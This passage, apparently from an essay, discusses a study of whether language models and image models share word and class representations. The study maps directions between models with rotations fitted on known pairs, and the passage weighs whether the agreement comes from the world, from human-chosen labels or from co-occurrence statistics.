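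*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) covers more kinds of model, but it relies on known pairs. It tests a version of the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text or images. For each word, Murphy and Brostow find the direction at an inner layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. This direction is *J*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is the word's vector at the output and *J* is a matrix describing how the final activations respond, on average, to small changes at the inner layer. For an image classifier, *u* is the weight vector for a class, such as a kind of animal.

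They then fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's using some of the words, and test it on words they left out. After centring, a rotation and a change of scale can match two sets of directions exactly only if the inner products between directions agree, apart from scale. Testing whether two models differ by a rotation therefore tests whether their words stand in the same relations.

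Murphy and Brostow test a rotation by adding a rotated direction to the second model's activations and measuring the effect. They compare this with the effect of using the best linear map, which may also stretch the space, and with the effect of the second model's own direction for the same word.

| From and to | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to language model of another family | Correlation with the side effects of the own direction (late layers) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
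| Language model to Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images and text | Answers that name the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL, an image generator | Images that show the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in the class's relative score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | Rise in the word's relative score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

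Rotations do nearly as well as more flexible linear maps in most of these tests. The image classifiers are the most interesting case because they never saw any text. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of a class by about 20, and a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs had almost no effect. But the rise is less than a quarter of what the classifier's own direction produces. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, and the intended class beat all its relatives in only 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The rotation often carries over the general kind of thing and not the particular class.

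Every rotation in the study depends on known pairs. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 shared words to connect two language models, and nearly 600 class names to connect a language model to an image classifier. Their results show that the relations roughly agree once we know which words and classes correspond, but not that we could have found the pairs from the relations. The directions also come with labels, because each one starts from the weights a model uses to score a particular word or class. In that sense, the study compares the models' own readouts.

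### Shared relations and correct concepts

If the relations among activations are similar across models, the simplest explanation may be that the models have learned relations that exist in the world. Similarity between a model trained on text and one trained on images supports this more than similarity between two networks trained on the same data. But the relations can also be similar because people gave the models the same categories. All of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned five colour labels, and networks that also had to recognise orange might have shared a different arrangement of activations.

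The same concern applies to the image classifiers, which saw no text but learned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes that people had chosen and named. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn without such labels. They used linear probes to find class directions in these models, and those directions agreed less with the language models' directions than directions from networks with random layers did. The activations of vision models trained without labels do agree somewhat with those of language models, so human labels can't explain all the similarity. But labels may explain much of the agreement in the directions that drive the outputs.

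Models can also agree because they learned from similar text. Murphy and Brostow repeated the Qwen3-VL test with GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on how often words occur near one another. When rotated into Qwen3-VL, these vectors changed the reported object 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the language models' directions. Co-occurrence statistics therefore account for some of the effect, but not all.

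Disagreement doesn't show that a model has the wrong concepts either. Lässig's standard networks had much less consistent relations than the dropout networks but recognised digits about equally well.

Separately trained models seem to use differently rotated axes, and the distances between their predictions tend to agree, so we can often compare their geometry without choosing a common set of axes. But even if the models agreed perfectly, we could not use that agreement to choose between the inventories. If a thousand networks all placed the four words at the corners of a square, the inventory of two concepts and the inventory of four would both fit every network.
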